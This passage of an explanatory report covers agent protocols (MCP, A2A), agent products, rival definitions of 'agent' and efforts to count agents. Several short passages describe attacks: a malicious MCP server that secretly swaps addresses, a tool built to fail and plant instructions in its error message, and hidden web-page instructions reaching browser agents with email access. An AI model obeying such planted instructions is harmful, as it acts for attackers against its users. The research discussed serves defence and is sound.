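3. The model replies with a call to `search_orders`. The host checks its permissions and works out which server the tool belongs to. The client then sends the request below.
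4. The server queries the database and returns the result under the same `id`.
5. The host adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

In simplified form, the body of the request in the third step looks like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_orders",
            "arguments": {"discount": 10,
                          "since": "2026-11-01"}}}
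```

And the server's reply:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
            "text": "3 orders: 1041, 1057, 1062"}]}}
```

The model's role in calling tools has hardly changed since OpenAI introduced function calling in 2023. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how the scaffold communicates with the tool. An MCP server on the internet is therefore evidence that somebody has made a tool available to agents, but not that any agent has used it.

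Until July 2026, each Model Context Protocol connection began with a handshake in which client and server agreed on a version and a set of features, and many servers then had to keep a record of the session. The current version, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), removes the handshake and the need to keep that record. Each request now carries its own version and client details, so when a busy server runs as several copies, any of them can answer. If a tool needs confirmation before it deletes something, the server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached.

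In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and a server receives only what it needs. The host must also enforce the security rules. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, point out that many local servers run with all the privileges of the agent that started them. They describe a malicious "Google Maps" server whose tool descriptions look harmless but whose code secretly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. They propose giving each server a list of permissions, like those Android uses for apps. This blocked most of the attacks they tried and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

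### What connected tools cost

Tool descriptions take up context before the user has asked for anything. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five servers with 58 tools, whose descriptions use about 55,000 tokens, more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window. GitHub's 35 tools account for 26,000 of those tokens. Anthropic had seen descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

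The scaffold resends these descriptions with every model call, so they would raise the total for the five-call bug fix from 35,000 tokens to 310,000. MCP's July 2026 version has servers list their tools in a fixed order, partly so that providers can reuse earlier computation. This reuse lowers the cost, but the descriptions still take up the same space in the context window.

Too many tools can also cause the model to make mistakes, especially when their names are similar. Anthropic introduced a search tool that loads a tool's description only when the model searches for it. In a setup with more than 50 tools, this cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%. The newer Opus 4.5 gained less, from 79.5% to 88.1%, perhaps because it was already better at choosing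 among many tools.

Tool results are the other large use of tokens. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another, the text passes through the model twice, which Anthropic estimates could add 50,000 tokens. The model can instead write a short program that calls both tools and passes the transcript between them. In one Anthropic example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. When Anthropic measured a built-in version on complex research tasks, the average reduction was much smaller, at 37% (from 43,588 tokens to 27,297).

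Running programs that a model has just written creates new risks. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on ten MCP servers and confirmed that code execution saved tokens and time. They also identified 16 classes of attack on code execution. In one, a malicious tool is built to fail and return an error message that contains instructions. The model reads the message to correct its program, and may write the attacker's instructions into the next version.

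### What Agent2Agent adds

A shop's agent can use MCP to query a database, but a courier company may not want to expose its database, tools or prices to that agent. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent can hand work to another without seeing how that agent works. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarizes the protocol as four objects: an agent card, a task, a message and an artifact.

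If the shop's agent needs a courier to collect a parcel, it reads the agent card that the courier publishes, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the courier's agent can do and how to reach it. The shop's agent then sends a message asking for a collection tomorrow. The courier's agent opens a task, gives it an ID and changes its state from "submitted" to "working". If the courier needs a gate code, the state becomes "input required" and the shop's agent sends the code under the same ID. When the state becomes "completed", the shop receives an artifact, in this case a shipping label. Some tasks take hours, so the shop's agent can check back at intervals, keep a connection open or leave an address for notifications.

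The shop's agent receives no information about whether the courier uses a model, or which one. A fixed program could publish an agent card and return shipping labels, and a single card could represent a team of twenty agents. Counting agent cards would therefore give a poor estimate of the number of agents by almost any definition.

### Who governs the standards

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set up on 9 December 2025. The other two founding projects were goose, an agent from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). A rival protocol from IBM merged into A2A that August. The first stable version of A2A came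 out in March 2026, and the protocol joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026.

The foundation's board controls the budget, membership and admission of new projects, while each project's maintainers keep control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for influence over strategy and spending. No single vendor can now change the standards alone, but the largest sellers of agents still have much of the power.

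Governments play a smaller part. Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the US standards agency NIST offers voluntary guidelines and conducts security research, but it leaves industry to write most of the standards.

### Computer use, Operator and deep research

Many programs and websites have no interface for tool calls. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a test feature that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate such software by looking at a screen, moving a cursor, clicking and typing (Anthropic, 2024). The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, carries out the click it chooses, and sends another screenshot. PPC Land reported that Claude completed 14.9% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, or 22.0% when allowed more steps, while the next-best system completed 7.8%. People complete about 72%, according to *Claude Controls Computers*. Later models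 have far exceeded Claude's launch scores.

Developers had to build their own software around computer use, but OpenAI's Operator, released on 23 January 2025, was a finished product. ChatGPT subscribers could use it to order groceries or fill in a form in a browser that ran on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train its model on buttons, menus and text fields. The Decoder noted that users could run several tasks at once. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords and refused some risky tasks, including banking transactions, according to InfoQ (2025).

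Deep research followed on 2 February 2025, two months after Google released a Gemini feature with the same name. It spent 5 to 30 minutes on a task, read up to hundreds of sources and wrote a report with citations. Earlier chat assistants could search, but they rarely followed one finding to the next for that long. OpenAI warned that deep research could treat rumours as reliable information and often failed to show how uncertain its findings were. It also could not act on the websites it read. Operator could, but it was less suited to long reading, and OpenAI combined the two in ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025.

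### Coding agents, Manus and browser agents

Programmers had used AI to complete lines of code since 2021, but they still had to run the code themselves and paste any errors back to the AI. Anthropic's Claude Code, released as a preview on 24 February 2025, worked in the programmer's terminal, where it could read a whole project, edit files, run tests and try again. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex followed on 16 May. It ran each task on a separate copy of the project on OpenAI's servers, so a programmer could assign several repairs, close her laptop and review the proposed changes later.

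A Chinese start-up released Manus by invitation on 6 March 2025, applying the same approach to general office work. Manus had a cloud computer with a browser, a command line and a file system, whereas Operator had only a browser. It could turn a folder of CVs into a ranked spreadsheet or build a small website. Manus ran largely on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which showed that a company could sell a general agent without training a leading model of its own.

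Browser agents run in the user's own browser instead of a remote one. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October. Operator's remote browser started without access to the user's accounts, whereas these products could use the user's open tabs and signed-in sites. This made them more useful but also more dangerous, because instructions hidden in a web page could now reach an agent with access to the user's email.

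### Agent builders for companies

From late 2024, Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio let employees with little programming experience build agents. An employee describes the job in ordinary language, connects the agent to company records, and chooses an event that starts it, such as a new complaint. Earlier customer-service bots mostly followed scripts written for each kind of question.

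Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell services for running AI agents, and all three now support the A2A protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Customers can use these services to build either agents that run in a loop or workflows with fixed steps, and vendors often call both "agents". A vendor's total of "agents created" may also include many that customers tried once and abandoned.

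### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it as Clawdbot in November 2025 and renamed it twice in late January 2026, after Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude. It works with models from different companies, stores its memory in ordinary text files, and can read email, run commands and install skills written by other users.

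Most earlier products waited for a request, but OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent every half hour by default to check whether anything needs doing. This brings it closer to the pro-activeness that Wooldridge and Jennings required of agents in 1995, although the user still sets the timer and the standing instructions. It also makes the number of requests a poor measure of activity, because the agent can work all night without receiving one.

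Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum for these agents. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. After an owner told an agent to read the site's instructions, the heartbeat prompted it to return, post and reply to others. Agents wrote about their memory limits, complained about their owners and founded a mock religion. The posts may have reflected the large amount of forum conversation and science fiction in the language models' training data, and many owners had told their agents what to write, though some observers took the posts as a sign that agents were organising themselves.

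Within days, Moltbook showed about 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that the site had left its database open and that only about 17,000 people owned those accounts, roughly 88 each. One script could register accounts in bulk, and nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. The 1.5 million figure therefore counted registrations and did not show how many agents were running. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, with OpenClaw to continue under a foundation, and Meta bought Moltbook in March.

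### Teams of agents

In February 2026, OpenAI released a desktop app for supervising several Codex agents at once, and Anthropic added agent teams to Claude Code. In an agent team, one agent divides up the work and the others can message one another directly, whereas earlier sub-agents could only report back to the agent that had started them. These teams meet the narrower definition of "agentic AI", which requires several coordinated agents.

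Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested a simpler arrangement that month. He had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Each copy chose its next task and marked it as taken so that no other copy would start it. After about two weeks and nearly $20,000 in fees, they had written 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The project took almost 2,000 sessions, so it could count as one agent system, 16 agents or almost 2,000 runs.

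By August 2026, companies were also connecting agents with different owners. Huawei uses A2A to let Celia, the assistant built into its phones, pass long tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat so that a phone's assistant can start a message or a call, with authorisation required on both sides. A single request to Celia may therefore start several agents that the user did not choose.

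Agents also use ordinary software. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, said in July 2026 that agents made nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This is a share of queries, not users, and an agent investigating one fault can send dozens of queries where an engineer might send three.

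## How engineers, vendors and governments define the category, 2025–2026

By late 2024, companies were selling scripted workflows, browser assistants and coding tools as "agents". Anthropic found that some of its customers used the word for systems that work alone for long periods, and others for programs that follow a set procedure. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, calls both "agentic systems". It reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools, and calls those that follow a fixed path "workflows".

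### Definitions from people who build agents

Anthropic's distinction is easy to apply to its simplest workflows, such as writing an advertisement and then translating it, but harder to apply to the pattern it calls "orchestrator-workers", in which a central model splits a task into parts and hands them to other models. Nobody can list the parts in advance, as with coding products that change many files, yet Anthropic classes the pattern as a workflow. People sorting products by this rule could easily disagree about whether a model that chooses its own subtasks is directing its own process.

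LangChain's definition of an agent is broader than Anthropic's. Its co-founder Harrison Chase, whom Bent quotes, defined an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps. Under this definition, a program is an agent if a model reads an email and picks which of two branches to follow. Anthropic calls the same design "routing" and classes it as a workflow rather than an agent.

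OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". This describes what the customer gets and places almost no limit on how the system works. An unsupervised email pipeline that sorts a shop's messages would qualify. OpenAI has also used "agent" in the names of a consumer product, ChatGPT agent, and a library for developers, the Agents SDK. Simon Willison, who collected these uses, considered OpenAI the biggest source of confusion about the term.

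Willison had distrusted the word "agent" for years. In *Building effective agents*, a note on Anthropic's guide, he complained that people who used the word assumed everyone else shared their definition. He once asked his Twitter followers for definitions and received 211, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. He changed his mind in September 2025. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025), he settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", because he had noticed that he could now say "agent" to other developers without explaining it.

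In his definition, "to achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping point. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because one agent can set a goal for a sub-agent. He also saw no need to mention memory, which the loop and its tools can already provide. The idea is older than his definition. In a joke picture that Josh Bickett posted in November 2023, the simplest and the wisest characters both define an agent as a language model in a loop with an objective, while the one in the middle cries over a complicated diagram.

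Willison bases his claim that developers agree on what "agent" means only on his own conversations with them. He still expected people outside that group to use the word for something like a travel agent or a replacement for human staff. He dislikes the second meaning most, because software cannot take responsibility for its decisions. He suspected that large companies often have staff replacement in mind when asked about their "agent strategy". If he is right, surveys of executives and programmers could measure different things even if they used the same question.

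### Agent washing and the 130 vendors

Vendors had a reason to use the word "agent" loosely, because buyers were looking for agents. In June 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) accused many vendors of "agent washing", or relabeling existing products as agents without adding substantial agentic capabilities. Its examples were chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation (software that repeats scripted clicks and keystrokes). Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real.

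The announcement does not list the 130, explain how Gartner assessed vendors, or give a threshold for "substantial". The Stack traced the figure to a Gartner report called "Avoid Agentic AI Failure", which the announcement offers to clients. The share is also uncertain. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, then 130 is at most 6.5%. But *Complimentary Gartner Report*, a marketing page from the agent vendor OneReach.ai, cites the same 130 out of "over a thousand" providers, which would allow a share of up to 13%.

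Some outlets also changed the unit from vendors to products or projects when they repeated the claim. ITPro reported 130 real *products*, although one vendor can sell several, and The Stack's opening paragraph refers to a small fraction of agent *projects*. Customers run projects, so a count of vendors doesn't directly measure them.

Gartner makes money from this uncertainty. It sells research to companies that buy software, has a separate service for those that make it, and also used the June announcement to advertise its conferences. A buyer who has just read that most vendors are not real has a good reason to pay for advice on which ones are. Two months later, Gartner (2025) projected that agentic AI could, in the best case, account for about 30% of business application software revenue by 2035, and a forecast that large also creates demand for advice. OneReach.ai used the 130 figure to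 promote its own platform.

The estimate may still be right. Relabelling was probably common, and Gartner's remark that many supposed uses of agents do not need one is consistent with Anthropic's advice that a single model call is often enough. But outsiders cannot check the figure, and it would change with the definition of an agent. For example, scripted process automation is an agent by Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition, since it reads a screen and acts on it, and a chatbot that picks between two branches meets LangChain's definition.

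Labels can also change without any deception. In *Agentic AI*, an article from the research lab of France's data protection authority, Darous (2026) points out that people use "conversational agent" for everything from the simplest chatbot to a system with many tools. Siri and Alexa used to be called "voice assistants", and similar products are increasingly called "conversational agents", though they do much the same things for users.

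### Whether "agentic AI" needs several agents

Engineers mostly argued about what "agent" meant, while researchers and officials gave "agentic" a meaning of its own, which *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) set out in May 2025. The paper uses "AI agent" for a single system that completes a well-defined task with tools, such as customer support or email filtering. It reserves "agentic AI" for several specialised agents that divide up a goal, communicate and coordinate, such as a team of research assistants. Sapkota and colleagues wanted designers to match the system to the problem, and evaluators to test teams for faults that a single agent cannot have, such as two agents working at cross-purposes.

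These are good reasons to distinguish teams from single agents. However, the definition also describes agentic AI as having persistent memory and breaking down tasks as it works, and a single coding agent can do both. The number of agents can also change during use. Claude Code can answer one request alone and start sub-agents for the next, so it would change from an AI agent to agentic AI between requests.

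The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted much the same distinction in November 2025 and recommended Sapkota and colleagues' paper as further reading. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) gives the example of a medical system in which one agent reads scans, another fetches patient records, a third suggests diagnoses and a fourth coordinates the rest. According to the report, single agents for writing code or serving customers "cannot be considered Agentic AI", partly because people still supervise them closely. The EDPS thought nobody had yet built a truly autonomous system of this kind for complex business processes.

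The report does not keep to this definition. Its foreword describes agentic AI as systems that decide, act and reach goals without constant human intervention, and does not mention multiple agents. An estimate beside the chapter's text puts the agentic AI market at 3.6 billion US dollars in 2024. That figure must cover much more than the systems the EDPS defined.

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, also distinguished AI agents from agentic AI. According to PPC Land, its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compared 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, usually in the form of actions, but only four mentioned data or input. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD summary, calls the terms "AI agent" and "agentic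 AI" "not interchangeable". It defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals, and says agentic AI "generally refers to" several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over extended periods.

The OECD does not apply the distinction between AI agents and agentic AI in its own evidence on growth. That evidence includes a count of code projects that use "agentic AI frameworks". Auto-GPT and BabyAGI lead the frameworks it names, and Sapkota and colleagues class both as AI agents.

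Other public bodies disagree on the definition. The table draws on Darous's comparison of European definitions, Osmond and Jego's survey for New Zealand, and the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's website. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal.

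| Body | What it means by "agentic AI" | Can one agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Several coordinated agents working over long periods | Generally no |
| EDPS | A system that coordinates several agents | No |
| Australia's Digital Transformation Agency | A class of coordinated agents or AI systems | Apparently not |
| Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) | One or more agents | Yes |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Language or foundation models combined with other tools | Yes |
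| New Zealand's business ministry | A program that designs its own workflow and uses tools for a user | Yes |

After quoting the OECD, the French research institute Inria (2026) concluded that all the definitions stress collaboration between several agents, but at least three in the table do not.

### One customer-service system, four verdicts

Suppose the online shop wants software to handle refund requests. In the first version, a language model labels each message "refund", "delivery" or "other". Fixed code then looks up the order, has the model write a reply suited to that label, and sends the reply without anyone checking it.

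The shop later replaces this with a single model that has three tools, for finding orders, reading the refund policy and issuing refunds. The model chooses the sequence of tool calls and continues until it has settled the request. A year later the shop splits the job among an agent for orders, an agent for payments and a third that coordinates them.

| Definition | Labels and fixed code | One model, tools in a loop | Three coordinated agents |
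|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Agentic system", but not an agent | Agent | Agents |
| LangChain | Agent | Agent | Agents |
| Willison | Not an agent | Agent | Agents |
| OECD | Arguably an AI agent, but not agentic AI | AI agent, but not agentic AI | Agentic AI |

Anthropic's row comes directly from its guide, which gives sorting customer-service queries as an example of a workflow and open-ended customer support as a good use for an agent. The first version's classification under the OECD's definition is less certain, because the definition requires a system to adapt to changing inputs, and it is debatable whether a program that only picks a label does so.

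The first column shows that Anthropic and the OECD use "agentic" differently. Anthropic uses it more broadly than "agent", so the first version is agentic without being an agent. Under the OECD's narrower usage, the same software could be an agent but not agentic.

The choice of definition can change a count greatly. If 100 shops use the first version, 20 the second and 5 the third, then 125 shops have an agent by LangChain's test, 25 have one by Willison's, and only 5 have agentic AI in the OECD's sense. All three totals would be correct, and a headline writer could call any of them the number of shops using agentic AI.

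### Rules that leave the term open

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, does not define agents. The European Commission's FAQ entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing categories are enough. An agent usually contains a general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission says people "sometimes" use "agentic AI" for several agents together and that the relation between the terms is still changing. Another Commission document, a report on the European market that Osmond and Jego quote, states without qualification that agentic AI is a multi-agent system.

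The shop's legal duties do not depend on whether its software counts as an agent. All three versions interact with customers, so the transparency rules that began to apply on 2 August 2026 would probably cover them all. Stricter duties for high-risk uses, which include some uses in hiring, start in December 2027 or August 2028. However, the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra obligations for the model's developer.

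Some lawyers and politicians doubt that existing legal categories fit AI agents. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The Commission's answer has since become firmer. In a May 2026 note, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, the law firm ECIJA interpreted the updated guidance as expressly confirming that the AI Act covers agents, but the Commission still describes its views as preliminary.

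*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act faces significant obstacles because its drafters finished it before agents came into wide use. Osmond and Jego give an example. The Act assigns separate duties to the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. If a company takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and lets it write to a customer database, the company has created most of the danger itself, but Osmond and Jego find no clear framework in the Act for who is then responsible for what. Defining "agent" would not resolve this serious objection, because legislators would still have to say who is responsible for the loop and its permissions.

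The US standards agency, NIST, took an even looser approach. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* refers to "AI agents capable of autonomous actions" and gives examples such as writing code, managing email and shopping, but does not formally define the term. NIST may not need a formal definition, because its guidelines are voluntary.

Singapore published the first government framework specifically for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* quotes its definition, which covers systems that plan across several steps to reach set objectives "using AI agents". The framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, so it lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal. The shop's second version has these features, so Singapore's framework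 probably covers it, whether or not a single agent counts as "agentic AI" elsewhere.

### A survey of eleven frameworks

Osmond and Jego compared eleven definitions with the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found fault with every definition. They rejected levels of autonomy as a way of defining agents and identified three other recurring mistakes: defining agentic AI by the number of agents, describing software in terms of human thought, and mistaking stored text for learning.

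Their most convincing argument is about the number of agents. One model in a loop with permission to change a live database can do more harm than a dozen models that only exchange messages. The EDPS report unintentionally supports them, since it attributes the privacy risks of agentic AI to autonomy, memory and access to tools and databases, all of which a single agent can have. Still, the OECD defines single agents as well as teams, so its wording is a problem only if someone writes rules for "agentic AI" alone.

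Osmond and Jego's complaint about human terms is weaker. The government of New South Wales says agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide", and they reply that a language model only predicts tokens. That is how the model produces its output, but "plan" fairly describes writing a list of steps and then following it. They even criticise the UK regulator for saying that agents *mimic* some types of reasoning, though the regulator concedes their point by using that word. Their own proposed definition uses human terms too, describing the system as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". It also lists "other agents" among the things the system has access to, so a strict reader could think it requires a second agent, which they say is unnecessary.

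On memory, they are right that the model inside a deployed agent normally stays the same during use. What looks like learning is usually text from the scaffold's long-term memory. But they go too far in saying that such a system "has not changed at all". If the shop's agent saves a note to approve one customer's refunds without checking, it will treat that customer differently tomorrow, and a test run last month would not show this. For a privacy regulator, the saved text is also personal data, whether or not saving it is called learning.

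Osmond and Jego's choice of documents makes the verdict on all eleven less damning. One is a press release from the Bank of Singapore about a tool for writing reports on the sources of clients' wealth, and another is an academic working paper on AI that obeys treaties. For Singapore, they used the general AI framework of 2020, although the one for agentic AI came out two months before their paper. For the OECD, they used its definition of an AI system rather than its February paper on agents. The EU AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework were not written to define agentic AI.

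Osmond and Jego blame the errors on lawyers and officials drafting without engineers. This cannot explain the multi-agent definition, because Sapkota and colleagues, who proposed it, were in university engineering and informatics departments. According to PPC Land, the contributors to the OECD paper that repeated the definition also included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

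### Whether a loose word does any harm

Bent argues that "agent" is now used so broadly that it hinders research. Two papers at one leading AI conference used the word in their titles, one for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and the other for systems that learn games such as hide and seek through reinforcement learning. Specialists can quickly tell these apart, but the ambiguity causes more difficulty in benchmarking, because each team tests whatever it takes an agent to be, and in policy. Bent notes that one advocacy group's terms, "agenticity" and "agentiality", had already appeared in public policy writing.

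Botti worries instead that people who rename a field will not read its literature. Researchers on multi-agent systems began work around 1990 on KQML, a language for programs to query one another and share information, and in 1996 a standards body called FIPA began issuing rules for communication between agents. Others developed auctions for assigning tasks and reputation measures to help an agent decide whom to deal with. The shop's agent could use reputation measures today. A courier's agent card describes what the courier's agent can do, but the shop also needs to know which couriers deliver on time.

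This criticism applies most strongly to the OECD's sense of "agentic AI", since "multi-agent system" already meant several coordinated agents. The old solutions may not all carry over, because the earlier languages depended on formal vocabularies that both sides had to adopt, while a language model can often work from a description in ordinary English. Botti accepts that agents built on language models are new and promising, and asks their developers to start from what is already known.

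The usual reply is that a field can make progress with a loose term, as Wooldridge and Jennings suggested in 1995. Developers who disagree about whether the email pipeline is an agent can still share a protocol, and the European Commission can apply the AI Act to a system without settling that question. People also agree on the clearest cases. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whom Bent quotes, says that prompting a model once is clearly not an agent, while a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is. He calls the cases in between a "gray zone".

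A shop owner choosing software can try a borderline product without deciding whether it is an agent, but somebody counting agents has to classify every such product.

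## Counting products and surveying organisations, 2024–2026

The AI Agent Index deals with borderline products by publishing its inclusion rules. The 2025 edition, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026, lists 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. They turned each of several properties that other researchers had used to grade agents into a test that someone could apply by reading a product's documentation. They did not try to define an agent.

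### How 95 candidates became 30

A system had to pass all four tests of agency:

- Autonomy: the user and the agent at least share the planning and the work, which is L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale.
- Goal complexity: the agent accepts a broad request without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- Environmental interaction: the agent can write to a computer as well as read from it, and it chooses its own tools.
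- Generality: the agent copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks related to the ones it knows.

The coding agent that fixed the online shop's discount bug in four tool calls would pass. A chat assistant that only searches the web would fail the third test, and the email pipeline would fail the second. The threshold of three tool calls is arbitrary, but two people applying it have a fair chance of agreeing. The autonomy test is less clear. Staufer and colleagues require a system to do most tasks alone and leave critical decisions to people, and say this corresponds to L2. That description sounds closer to L3 or L4, so they may have included products that their wording would exclude.

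The next stage tested impact, and a product passed if it met any one of four criteria: 10,000 Google searches, 20,000 GitHub stars, a developer worth at least a billion dollars, or a developer belonging to one of several groups of prominent AI companies. The last two criteria describe the company, so a large firm's agent passes even if hardly anyone uses it.

The third, practical stage required an agent to be open to the public, work without programming and handle general tasks. LangGraph had enough stars for the second stage but would fail here because it is a library for programmers. The Index excluded GitHub Copilot, which only does coding, but included Claude Code, which can do general work by writing code. Every version of the shop's refund agent would fail because the shop built it for itself. The Index therefore leaves out agents that companies build for internal use, which are probably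 a large part of what executives have in mind when they answer surveys.

Staufer and colleagues found the 95 candidates by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the most significant agents available, then checked the results against other lists and with two experts on Chinese products. Obscure agents had little chance of appearing, so this list was not a census either. The 30 entries also don't match companies or products one to one. OpenAI has several, including Codex and ChatGPT Atlas, while a company selling both ready-made agents and a tool for building similar ones got a single entry.

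### Release dates, shared models and missing safety information

Of the 30 agents, 24 were released or received a major agentic update in 2024 or 2025. Staufer and colleagues describe this as a surge in releases. That is probably right, but the Index is weak evidence for it. A list of currently prominent products will always lean towards recent ones, because it leaves out older products that failed. Counting updates also puts ChatGPT and Perplexity, both from 2022, in the recent group. The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index had the same problem, as its compilers searched from August 2024 to January 2025 and found that about half of their systems dated from the second half of 2024.

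Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only the developers of those models and Chinese companies use their own. If one of the three developers raised its prices or had an outage, many apparently separate products would be affected at once. Nine of the business products reduce this risk for their customers by letting them choose between models from different suppliers.

The Index records 45 facts about each agent, eight of them about safety, such as whether anyone outside the company has tested it. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Those 135 entries make up about 59% of the 227 gaps in the Index, although only 18% of its 1,350 entries are about safety.

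| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus had information in one. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, though some may have run tests and kept the results private. The researchers used only public documents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on just four agents.

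Business products may also look worse because their makers often treat safety as the customer's job. HubSpot can't test an agent before its customer configures it, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model, so it's possible that no one has tested the model and configuration together.

### Why 67, 30 and 600 do not form a trend

The 2024 edition listed 67 systems, more than twice as many as the next one, although the number of agents on the market had almost certainly not fallen. The first edition covered many agents from university research groups and did not exclude specialised ones. Most of its entries specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. A year later, the general-purpose test excluded agents that only write code, which removed much of the largest group.

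Staufer and colleagues also wanted more detail on fewer systems. They kept only nine of the old fields unchanged and added 16 new ones. Measuring change between the two years would require applying the same rules to both.

By contrast, the commercial directory AIAgentsList.com lists over 600 systems and products, according to Staufer and colleagues, who put the directory's word "agentic" in quotation marks. A longer directory is more useful to shoppers, and its owner has little reason to exclude borderline products.

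| Count | What it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Entries in the 2025 Index | Passes tests of agency, impact and practicality |
| 67 | Systems in the 2024 Index | Agentic, including academic and specialised systems |
| About 130 | Vendors that Gartner called real | Not published |
| Over 600 | Directory entries | Presented as agentic |

These counts cover different things, so they don't contradict one another. Dividing 30 by 600 would not give the share of agents that are "genuine", since many of the other 570 may also qualify but be too specialised or too little known for the Index.

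### Papers and web searches

According to Staufer and colleagues, Google Scholar recorded more than twice as many papers mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in 2020 to 2024 combined. Such a large rise surely reflects a real increase in research, but the count depends on which words papers use. A medical imaging paper that mentions agentic AI in its last paragraph is counted, while a 2023 paper on "autonomous language agents" might not be. Botti's complaint that researchers were relabelling older work on multi-agent systems also applies, since a team could add to the total by changing a paper's title.

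Search counts have different problems, including ambiguous product names. To estimate public interest in each product, the researchers added up Google searches for its five most popular search terms, using figures from the marketing company Ahrefs. They had GPT-5.2 propose the terms and told it to avoid ambiguous ones. "Comet" alone was unsuitable for Perplexity's browser because people also search for astronomical comets. Claude Code reached 348,625 searches in its busiest month.

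That number could include a student who searched forty times and an engineer who looked the product up once and then used it every day. Someone whose employer has added an agent to its sales software may never search for it. The researchers accept that their method favours consumer products. They also chart the growth in new search terms for agent products, which can rise just because companies rename their products. A product renamed twice, as OpenClaw was, would add three sets of search terms.

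### What McKinsey and KPMG asked

Surveys can capture private use that does not appear in registers or search counts. The most quoted result is from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in June and July 2025, in which 62% of 1,993 respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

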